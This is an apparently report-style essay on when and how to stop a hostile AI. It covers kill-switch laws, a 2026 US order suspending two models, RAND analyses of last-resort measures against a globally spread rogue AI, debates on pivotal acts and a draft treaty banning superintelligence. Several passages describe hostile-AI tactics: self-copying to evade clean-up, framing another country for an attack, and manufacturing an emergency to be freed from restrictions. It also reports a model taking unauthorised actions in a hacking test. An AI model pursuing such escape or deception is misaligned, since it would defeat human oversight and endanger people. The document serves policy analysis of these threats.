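US politicians have proposed a "kill switch" law that would have the affected company disable or throttle several technical processes to shut down a rogue agent, the German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026. This could help when the company is slow or reluctant to act, but would help little when the company has lost control of the machines. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

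### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already forced a developer to take models offline, although not because they were hostile. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all its customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

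CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had to cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that both models were off and called the order unprecedented. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

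The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. DW reports that the government acted after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including looking for security risks and addressing them. A small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before.

The episode shows that the last step of a response can be very quick. Anthropic had described its model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and those people lost it within about a day. The company obeyed even though it disagreed and withdrawing its best models was against its commercial interest. Companies may be slow to switch off a profitable system voluntarily, but a legal order can make them do it quickly.

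It also shows that governments sometimes act without strong evidence. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would probably lead to fewer mistakes but take longer.

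But the withdrawal was an easy test. The government was worried about people misusing the models, and nothing suggests that either model tried to stay online. Anthropic knew where they were running and only had to stop serving them. It must also have kept the weights, since it restored the service so quickly. Cutting off a hostile AI's customers would not have stopped copies on stolen machines, nor would it by itself have stopped copies working inside the company.

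The withdrawal also did not uncover the more worrying problem with Mythos 5. The unauthorised actions in AISI's hacking test began on 25 July, 24 days after the models returned, and Mythos 5 took most of them. A government may be able to stop a model overnight but not know which model to stop, or why.

### When copies are running everywhere

An AI that has spread to thousands of computers in many countries has no operator who could shut it down if ordered to. Suppose it has 1,000 copies, and a worldwide clean-up has an independent 99.9% chance of removing each one. The chance of removing them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If one copy survives and the number of copies doubles every three days, there will be about 1,000 again after a month. Defenders would have to keep repeating the clean-up against an AI that had seen how the last one worked.

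In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts that the United States could use at short notice and without other countries' help. He assumes that the AI has spread or will soon spread around the world, that it can survive without human maintenance, and that people have already established that it is about to cause a catastrophe.

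The most violent option is an electromagnetic pulse, which the US could produce by exploding nuclear warheads in space. The pulse can damage electronics on the ground, but one explosion's strongest effects cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, data centre buildings might protect the computers inside. The pulses would probably damage electricity grids badly, and people would need electricity and communications to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might retaliate because they couldn't tell the attack from a first strike. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable. If defenders know which data centres the AI is running in, they would do better to cut the power there, and if they don't, they would have to attack a large part of the world.

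The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading further and to keep its copies from coordinating, but the internet has no central switch. The most practical target might be the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use, because nine of the 12 organisations that operate its main servers have their headquarters in the US. If those servers went down, most attempts to look up a website would fail after about a day, but a clever AI could connect using the numerical addresses directly.

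Defenders could also attack the physical network, which has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The remaining traffic could take other routes, including satellites and companies' private cables. Banking, public safety, industry and the armed forces all depend on the internet, so shutting it down would severely harm people. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to hunt down every copy without the internet to help them organise.

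The third possibility is to send specialised AI after the rogue one. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete its copies. In principle, these programs could reach any machine that the rogue AI could, while doing far less damage than the other two options. But people could lose control of them too, and restrictions that prevented this might also make them too weak to win. Defenders could, however, run them on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal. Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

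Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer to an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore vital. This partly supports the pivotal-act view, because it suggests that the point of no return comes no later than global spread by a very capable AI. Anyone who plans to wait for visible hostility must finish intervening before then. But Vermeer deliberately left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI and local measures such as disconnecting data centres, so his findings don't show that a response would fail while the AI was still confined to a few places.

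Some people doubt that a rogue AI would get as far as Vermeer assumes. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes the summer's break-ins seriously but doubts that they foreshadow AIs overthrowing governments by military force. He thinks seizing power that way is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. If he is right, defenders have more time against an AI that needs an army, but not against one that needs only a weapon it could develop quietly. Steckler also warns that badly controlled AI could do large-scale harm well short of a takeover, especially in military use.

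### A rehearsal with government officials

Vermeer's paper starts after somebody has identified the culprit. An exercise he helped run at RAND explored what happens before that. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the heads of departments who advise the President on national security, in two-hour sessions that required no preparation.

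In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

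The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had done it, they thought the US would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government could hardly do that while mobilising against China.

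Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They also wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer later judged unpromising. Because the agents did not communicate, the players also wanted to better understand what such a system might be trying to achieve.

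Blaming the wrong culprit could therefore do more harm than delay alone. If the copies doubled every three days, they would multiply about fivefold during the week between the two turns. A government that spent that week preparing for war with China would also damage a relationship it would soon need. A hostile AI that understood this would have good reason to make its attack look like another country's.

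Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. The players suggested strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could begin them on the first day. But the players were unsure which systems were most vulnerable and whether anyone could shut them down selectively. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that made and operated the machines.

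The players also found that they lacked most of what the second turn required. They had no detailed response plan, no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI and not enough backups for essential systems. Much of the relevant expertise is in private companies. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed to organise a response. In two runs, players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

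The players' pessimism partly reflects the scenario, which gave them a week's delay and a hostile AI that had already spread everywhere. The exercise doesn't show how likely either condition is. It is better evidence about preparation, since the gaps the players found would also slow a response to a much weaker AI.

### Whether a friendly AGI could do the job

If people are too slow, perhaps a friendly AGI could respond for them. It could read the logs in minutes, trace the hostile AI's copies across thousands of machines and act as fast as it does. The reader who raised the timing question had this kind of response in mind.

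Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that friendly AGIs would fail to protect the world from bad ones in many scenarios. Attack can be easier than defence, and an AGI's friendliness does not change that. People may also not trust a friendly AGI enough to let it act. Friendly AGIs would have limited resources, and they would have to prevent new bad AGIs from arising as well as fight existing ones. Byrnes thinks that better computer security, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems.

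Mistrust does the most damage to a late response. A friendly AGI that needs human approval for every step is only as fast as the people approving. Suppose a restricted AGI has a 60% chance of stopping the attack. Without restrictions it has a 90% chance if it is really friendly, and if it isn't, the result is a disaster. If q is the probability that it is friendly, removing the restrictions improves the odds only when

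0.9 × q > 0.6,

so people would have to be more than about 67% sure of it. If the restricted AGI already had an 80% chance, they would have to be about 89% sure. A desperate situation lowers the standard. A hostile AI that had passed for friendly might therefore gain from an emergency, or even create one, so that people would set it free.

The legal limits that the Existential Risk Observatory describes in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* would further restrict a friendly AGI. The hostile AI's copies may be on computers that belong to hospitals, foreign companies and private citizens. The quickest way to delete them would be to break into all these machines, which would be a crime in most countries. A government could legalize this in advance, but only for computers within its own borders.

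The Observatory's "single domain theorem" implies that the friendly AGI would also need permission to act in every domain that is sufficient on its own for a takeover. A commenter on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers nuclear weapons the biggest risk. A friendly AGI could protect every bank and hospital in the country and still lose if it had not been given access to the nuclear missiles.

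But the theorem matters less against a weak opponent. The Observatory itself thinks it plausible that the first AIs to seek power competently will be roughly equal or inferior to humanity, because AI regulation is so weak. An AI like this might not be able to win in any sufficient domain, and a restricted, law-abiding defender could be good enough. People would then have time to grant the defender more authority before a stronger opponent appeared, but they would have to act in that time.

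Byrnes suggests that only extreme measures may be feasible. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating an AGI, build a massive defence system, or use friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that they would not let people correct them or switch them off. Such an AGI could respond without waiting for approval, but if its makers had misjudged its goals, they could never correct the mistake. Only forcible prevention requires stopping other people's projects before a hostile AI exists. The other two measures also need years of work beforehand, but people could leave those projects alone until one became dangerous.

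### Deterrence and preparation

Other replies to Byrnes are less extreme. In comments on Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, readers suggested that a friendly AGI's lead, its ability to deter attacks and defensive preparation might be enough. A lead gives the defenders more computing power, as in Vermeer's third option, and lets them try out possible attacks before a weaker AI thinks of them. But the lead has to be in things the defenders can use at once. A friendly AGI that could design a vaccine in an hour would still need factories to make it and months to give the injections.

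Deterrence depends on what the hostile AI stands to lose. Let W be how much it values winning and P how much it values going on peacefully, and suppose that it gets nothing if it attacks and fails. If p is its chance of winning, it should attack when

p × W > P.

If a hostile AI values peace a fifth as much as victory, it will not attack until its chance of winning exceeds 20%. A strong friendly AGI could keep that chance below 20% for as long as it stayed ahead, so the two might coexist for years.

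This is a problem for a plan to shut down every AI that people recognise as hostile. An AI that expects to be shut down whatever it does has nothing to gain from peace, so P is close to zero and even a small chance of winning is worth taking. Recognising its hostility could then trigger the attack everyone hoped to avoid. Defenders would have to either strike before the AI learns they have recognised it or give it a reason to surrender, such as a credible promise to store its weights instead of deleting them. A paperclip maker would value storage only if it thought somebody might one day let it make paperclips.

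Deterrence also requires defenders to know whom to punish. RAND's players could not tell for a week whether the attacker was China or an AI agent, and an attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. An AI whose goals nobody understands would be difficult to threaten even if defenders identified it.

Defensive preparation avoids both difficulties, since a well-protected power station is harder to attack whoever the attacker is and whatever it wants. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers safeguards that would stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, instead of confining it or making it friendly beforehand. If these safeguards worked, they would also protect people from a company, criminal or state that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power, and openly available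 AI would no longer threaten human survival. However, no one has shown that they can stop a superintelligence.

Simpler preparations would help against less powerful systems. Power stations can have physical switches that no software can override, and governments can agree on procedures with data centre operators before they need them. The RAND players wanted secure communications and a back channel to Beijing. Vermeer also concluded that partners who had planned together could respond quickly and locally, with less need for drastic global action. Such planning speeds up the response without requiring anyone to attack a project that may be harmless, but it has to begin before a hostile AI exists. A government that first contacted Beijing during an attack would have to persuade Chinese officials, while the AI was still copying itself, that the Americans were not behind the attack.

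## What acting early costs and risks

A power station can install manual switches without harming any AI project. A pivotal act carried out before recognition does harm projects, and whoever carries it out cannot yet tell which of them would have produced a hostile AI. If a share h of them would have, then stopping them all means stopping

(1 − h) / h

friendly projects for each hostile one. If Carlsmith's 25% chance of scheming applied to every project, that would be three friendly projects for each hostile one. At 1% it would be 99. These ratios don't settle the matter, because a hostile AI could kill everyone, whereas stopping a friendly one costs people only what it would have done for them.

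The harm from stopping AI development depends mostly on how long the stop lasts. A six-month delay might be worthwhile if governments used it to make even small improvements in how they handle AI. A delay of ten years or more would deprive many people of treatments that could have saved them, and it is hard to justify unless AI threatens something catastrophic or irreversible. Other harms depend on who stops development and how.

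### A company that plans to shut down its rivals

Critch agrees that somebody may have to stop dangerous AI projects, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan on doing it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, which he posted in April 2022, he attacks an argument he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
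3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, though he would reword the second to say that "the world" allows the other projects to continue. He denies that the third follows. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has an AGI, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the company need not do everything alone and by force at the last minute.

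Events in 2026 partly support him. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release that April because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. According to Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, this led the Trump administration to set up pre-release reviews of AI models. A demonstration did move a sceptical government to act within months, but companies could decline the reviews.

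Critch also argues that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. He has in mind plans to hack competitors, destroy their chips, turn the public against them with automated media campaigns, or threaten them until they give up. A company with such a plan has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it. As the team grows, its members will distrust each other too, especially newcomers who disagree with the plan. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

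In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive might worry about developers who would break the law for the greater good to stop other companies. Those developers might later decide that the greater good required them to leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against their own employer.

Rivals will hear about the plan because people change jobs. They may then fear for their property and even their safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Critch expects this fear to make them race harder and take more risks, partly so they can carry out their own pivotal act first, which would increase the danger the plan is meant to remove.

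These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a company that has suffered this way. He was relieved that the successful AI companies of 2022 did not seem to hold this philosophy. Fear may also not make companies race much harder if they are already racing for money and prestige. But the plan would do a lot of harm even if it raised the chance of a catastrophe only slightly, and that harm doesn't depend on the company ever getting an AGI that could carry out the plan.

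### Emergency tools and who controls them

Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, which people could deploy quickly in many places and which would do much less collateral damage than bombs. But he opposes having AGI developers plan to build these devices. A developer would probably use its AGI to design or carry out the attack, and the AGI might be deceiving its makers.

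Such tools would be useful for a late response as well as an early one. They shorten the response delay, and a government could build them years in advance without attacking any project. But they could also be used for a pre-emptive strike, so other countries would have to trust whoever held them.

To avoid giving this power to a single holder, Critch proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of a decisive change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If one company imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some states and companies would design the emitters, and others would install them in their own territory. Critch thinks changing the world a piece at a time would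 cause less alarm. He admits that a pivotal process requires solving many coordination problems, and he does not predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment under the post, asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to be monitored. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He argued that Critch's proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague, and that nobody can tell whether it is less frightening until Critch makes it more specific.

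Other readers found practical problems. One thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would amount to a missile with a conventional warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing a missile at somebody's computers. If such a network monitored a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would attack a thousand machines a year by mistake. The same reader asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. Another argued that people could not do this much monitoring themselves, and that any software able to recognise a rogue AI would be complicated enough for the AI to hack. The AI would need to silence the alarm only until it had moved to machines the emitters could not reach.

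Yudkowsky is right that a worldwide system of this kind needs some coercion, but the amount could vary greatly. A government that installs emitters in its own data centres under its own laws is coercing companies it already regulates. If 190 countries did this voluntarily, force would be necessary only against the few that refused. A company that destroyed every GPU would use force against every country.

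It remains unclear whether so many governments would agree. A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* called this the biggest crux of the dispute. People who discuss pivotal acts usually picture a world like that of 2022, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does little good if they have no way to make the United Nations care. "Humanity should do X", the reader wrote, "is not a plan." On this account, they have considered Critch's alternative but are much more pessimistic about it than he is.

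Another reader suggested treating the choice as a trade-off between technical and political skill. Political skill would be unnecessary for somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement, as would technical skill for somebody who ruled the world. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. The reader added that a shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic can change politicians' priorities, even though it doesn't make them wiser, so it helps to have a plan and contacts ready beforehand.

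### Why governments would try to stop it

Many of the pivotal acts Yudkowsky discusses would give an AI company a decisive strategic advantage, which it would use for a fairly limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order. States could not rely on its promise to stop at restricting computers. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would respond if they saw it coming.

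A government in this position would also have to choose between acting before the company's AGI was ready and waiting to see what the company did with it, by which time the government might be unable to resist. Aligning the AGI would not reassure a foreign government, because the AGI would be aligned with somebody else. If China were about to switch on an AGI that was perfectly loyal to the Communist Party and able to disable every other country's computers, the United States might well consider attacking first.

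In theory, a company could build a system that destroyed hostile AIs as they appeared and otherwise left everyone alone. Governments would have much less reason to fear such a system, but they would need to verify before it was running that it would do nothing else, and there is no reliable way to do that.

Christiano concludes that anyone who prefers a pivotal act to ordinary political influence must be extremely confident that politics will fail. Someone who knew a lot about how governments work might have grounds for that confidence, but Christiano does not think Yudkowsky does.

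### A slow takeoff makes the act bloodier

Herd expects a fairly slow takeoff, in which the first AGI can't simply burn all GPUs. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he explains that its owners would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them, then set up elaborate surveillance to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war. A government would be more likely than a company to try it, but its attempt would also be more likely to start a nuclear war.

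Herd originally thought that the first AGI would probably not carry out a pivotal act, partly because its owners might lack the nerve. After discussing the post with readers, he came to think that the danger of letting AGIs spread is so obvious that the first groups with an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky.

One of those readers saw a contradiction in his argument. If whoever attacks first wins, then a pivotal act should work, since it is just a first attack by someone with good intentions. If a pivotal act is too difficult, then a malicious attacker couldn't keep a victory either, because new AIs would keep appearing. Herd answered that a pivotal act can succeed and still kill many people. Decent people may therefore put it off, which gives someone who doesn't mind killing people time to attack first, for example by ordering an AGI to build a hidden robot army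 or provoke a nuclear exchange.

This part of Herd's argument is about people's willingness to act, so better technology would not solve the problem. It also counts against waiting, because the risk rises as more groups have AGIs. Suppose each group with an AGI has an independent 5% chance of ordering an attack in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 14% with three groups and 40% with ten. Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of such AGIs controlled by a few governments, as it has so far survived with nine nuclear powers.

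### How much time it would buy

People usually justify a pivotal act by the time it would give researchers to work on alignment. In the Arbital example, fifty emulated researchers have practically unlimited time. But shutting down rival projects may not remove every reason to hurry. The members of the coalition that controls the AI could quarrel, their successors could have different goals, or the public could demand the cures that the AI seems able to provide.

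Suppose a limited AI permanently shuts down every competing project and guarantees that its makers' next AI will pursue exactly the goals they choose. They still have to choose the goals, and internal pressure gives them little time. One popular proposal, which looks fair, is to measure how much each person wants every possible future, adjust the scales so that everybody's preferences vary equally, and have the AI maximise the total. The makers adopt it, and nobody notices its flaw. Over many generations, the resulting AI gently persuades people to have fewer descendants and not to live too long, and humanity dies out even though everyone enjoys life and nobody objects.

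The story shows that a pivotal act could work perfectly and still leave people too little time to do what they wanted the time for. They would be safer if, years before the act, they had begun studying which goals to give an AI. Both the hurry and the hidden flaw are premises of the story, so it does not show that either is likely. It also does not show that the limited AI was a mistake, since in the story a different AI would otherwise have killed everyone much sooner.

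### A precedent from 1981

Countries have sometimes attacked a dangerous technology before anyone had used it. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli fighter-bombers destroyed a French-built nuclear reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had begun to operate. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. The attack took less than two minutes, and no Israelis died.

The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* says that nearly everyone condemned the strike at the time, that many later came to see it as a milestone in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that doubts about whether it worked have returned more recently.

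The case for Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osiraq reactor is that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the strike had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett argued that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which caused technical problems that Iraq had not solved by 1991. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter calls this the best defence of the strike but rejects it, because he doubts that the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb.

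Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make ranged from 1 kilogram a year, according to the CIA, to 8, according to Israel. The most sophisticated type of bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so making enough for one would have taken five years by the CIA's estimate and under eight months by Israel's. French technicians were constantly at the site. Reiter thinks they would have noticed any large diversion of material, and France would then have stopped supplying fuel.

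After the strike, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was destroyed, but it hid the new work from them.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the strike on Osirak made Iraq take a slower and more difficult technical route. But the strike also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, and a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons. Lewis (2005) had similarly written that the strike probably turned a "virtual" bomb programme into a very real one.

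Israel's strike on the reactor did not create Iraq's ambition to build a bomb, if Reiter is right. He reports that in 1975 Saddam publicly described buying the reactor as a step towards an Arab bomb, and that in 1979 he ordered his scientists to build a weapon, though the evidence for the 1979 order is a memoir by a scientist whose reliability others dispute. In 1990 the head of Iraq's programme expected to have enough uranium for one bomb only by 1993 or 1994. Still, the strike seems to have made Iraq try harder and hide its work better, and without the 1991 war it might have led to the bomb that Israel wanted to prevent.

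Other attacks on nuclear facilities had similarly modest results. Among 16 between 1942 and 2007, the peacetime strikes seem to have delayed the target's programme somewhat, while wartime raids often missed. The successful attacks came well before any threat was imminent, which is also when an attacker has the weakest justification under international law. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* distinguishes a pre-emptive attack, which stops an enemy who is about to strike and which most countries accept as self-defence, from a preventive attack on a threat that may develop later, which countries tend to condemn. In these terms, a pivotal act before a hostile AI exists would be preventive, though writers on AI usually call it pre-emptive. The institute adds that a sufficiently cautious government could justify attacking even a peaceful nuclear energy programme. The same reasoning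 would make friendly AI projects targets.

### How far the comparison carries

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that bombing the Osirak reactor was nothing like a pivotal act, which is supposed to leave nobody able to try again. Israel left Iraq with its scientists, its money and ten years to use them. The Osirak strike is therefore weak evidence against an act that would stop every project, but much better evidence against partial measures, such as the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect between rival states.

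Halfway measures might do even worse against AI. Unlike a reactor, a model can be copied and kept in several countries, so a strike on one data centre may destroy nothing that the company can't replace. Chips are harder to replace, because very few factories can make them. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on the Osirak findings, also warns that the effects of a strike depend on how advanced the target is. A country that has barely started may give up, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to do so. The leading AI developers are clearly in the second position.

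The most useful lesson for the timing question may be that a strike can drive a programme into secrecy. Foreign technicians worked at Iraq's reactor every day before the strike. Afterwards the weapons programme was out of sight, and the ruins gave the outside world a false sense of security. A failed pivotal act could likewise push AI projects into secrecy and leave outsiders falsely reassured. Hostility would then be recognised later, which could ruin the chance of intervening once it was visible.

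But this is one case, and historians still disagree about what Iraq would have done without the strike. Iraq also wanted a weapon to deter Israel, and the attack made that weapon seem more necessary. If an AI company's leaders came to believe that superintelligence would kill them too, an attack would not give them the same reason to continue.

### A ban by governments, without an AGI

Governments could also act before a hostile AI exists without anyone building an AGI to help them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, but their plan requires nothing of the first developer except to stop.

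The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computation anyone could use to train an AI.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took. People could still use existing models and develop specialised AI, such as self-driving car software.

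To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and bring them into monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues don't like this part but consider it necessary, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ calculations today, a hundred times the limit. If research continued at that pace, it would take

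log₃(100) ≈ 4.2

years for the ability to fit under the limit. A single discovery could also shorten this considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of progress by itself. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those, or should.

They also explain why governments should not delay a pause. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. Once a dangerous one exists, controlling training is no longer enough, because running the AI could cause a catastrophe. Governments would also have to control what everyone runs, which would be more invasive. Meanwhile, chips spread, and governments may build secret data centres. With its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government already tried to control who could use finished models.

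*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) bases the same argument on the AI supply chain. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, and large data centres are visible from space. Miotti argues that this makes a ban enforceable now, but that better algorithms and smaller chips could make it unenforceable within years. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Miotti urged governments to act instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Another incident would make the danger easier to prove, but a ban might be harder to enforce by then.

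A ban of this kind would still come before a hostile AI exists, as the pivotal-act view requires, but it avoids what most alarmed that view's critics. Nobody has to run a dangerous AGI to carry it out, and no company gains power over every government. Rivals would know the rules in advance and could check that others were following them.

The draft treaty could still lead to the use of force. It starts with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that tries to build superintelligence, but lets members go further to disrupt the work if those fail. In the worst case, this means a strike like the one on Osirak, backed by many countries instead of one. That support would make the strike more legitimate, but the target could still respond by hiding its next project.

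Scher and colleagues admit several other drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and investors and companies would lose money. A government could also abuse its new powers to track chips and researchers. They reply that a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in tyranny, because one to ten people might control the result. This assumes those people could control it, but the main reason for the treaty is that they probably couldn't. If the AI is hostile, the risk of oppressive government should be weighed against the risk of extinction.

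The treaty is also less secure than destroying the chips, because a country that left the agreement could start training almost immediately. If the members had dismantled the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade. The researchers chose the weaker version because they thought governments were more likely to accept it, and because it lets people keep the AI they already have.

When they published the draft in November 2025, they saw no political will for it, but this has begun to change. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in both the US and the UK. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary,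 proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the AI race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical solutions to follow.

The readers who told Critch in 2022 that nobody could persuade institutions were therefore too pessimistic about getting institutions' attention. They may still be right that nobody can persuade institutions to act, since introducing a bill is much easier than enforcing a worldwide ban. Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. This is true of a state that believes superintelligence is uncontrollable, but one that thinks its own engineers could control it has a strong interest in being the only one to try.

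Some proposals are less demanding. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. A shorter delay requires less sacrifice and may be easier to agree on, though it helps only if people use the time to make superintelligence safe. The MIRI draft sets no date and suggests lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods work. If a secret project seemed close to superintelligence before then, the members would have to decide whether to keep the ban or abandon it and try to build superintelligence first.

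## Choosing when to act: the trade-off in numbers and the proposed triggers

Acting early does harm even if nobody would have built a hostile AI, while waiting does harm only if one appears and wins. A small model can show which choice is better under given assumptions. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and its inputs are guesses.

### A simple model of the choice

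Let p be the chance that a system is hostile, s the chance that early action would stop it, and q the chance that people who waited would still stop it. Let c be the harm done by early action as a share of the harm done by losing a conflict, so c = 0.02 means that acting early does 2% as much harm as losing. The model leaves out false alarms and any harm the AI does before a late response stops it.

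People who act early pay c and still lose with probability p(1 − s). People who wait lose with probability p(1 − q). Acting early is therefore better when

c + p(1 − s) < p(1 − q),

which simplifies to

c < p(s − q).

The right side is the highest price worth paying for early action.

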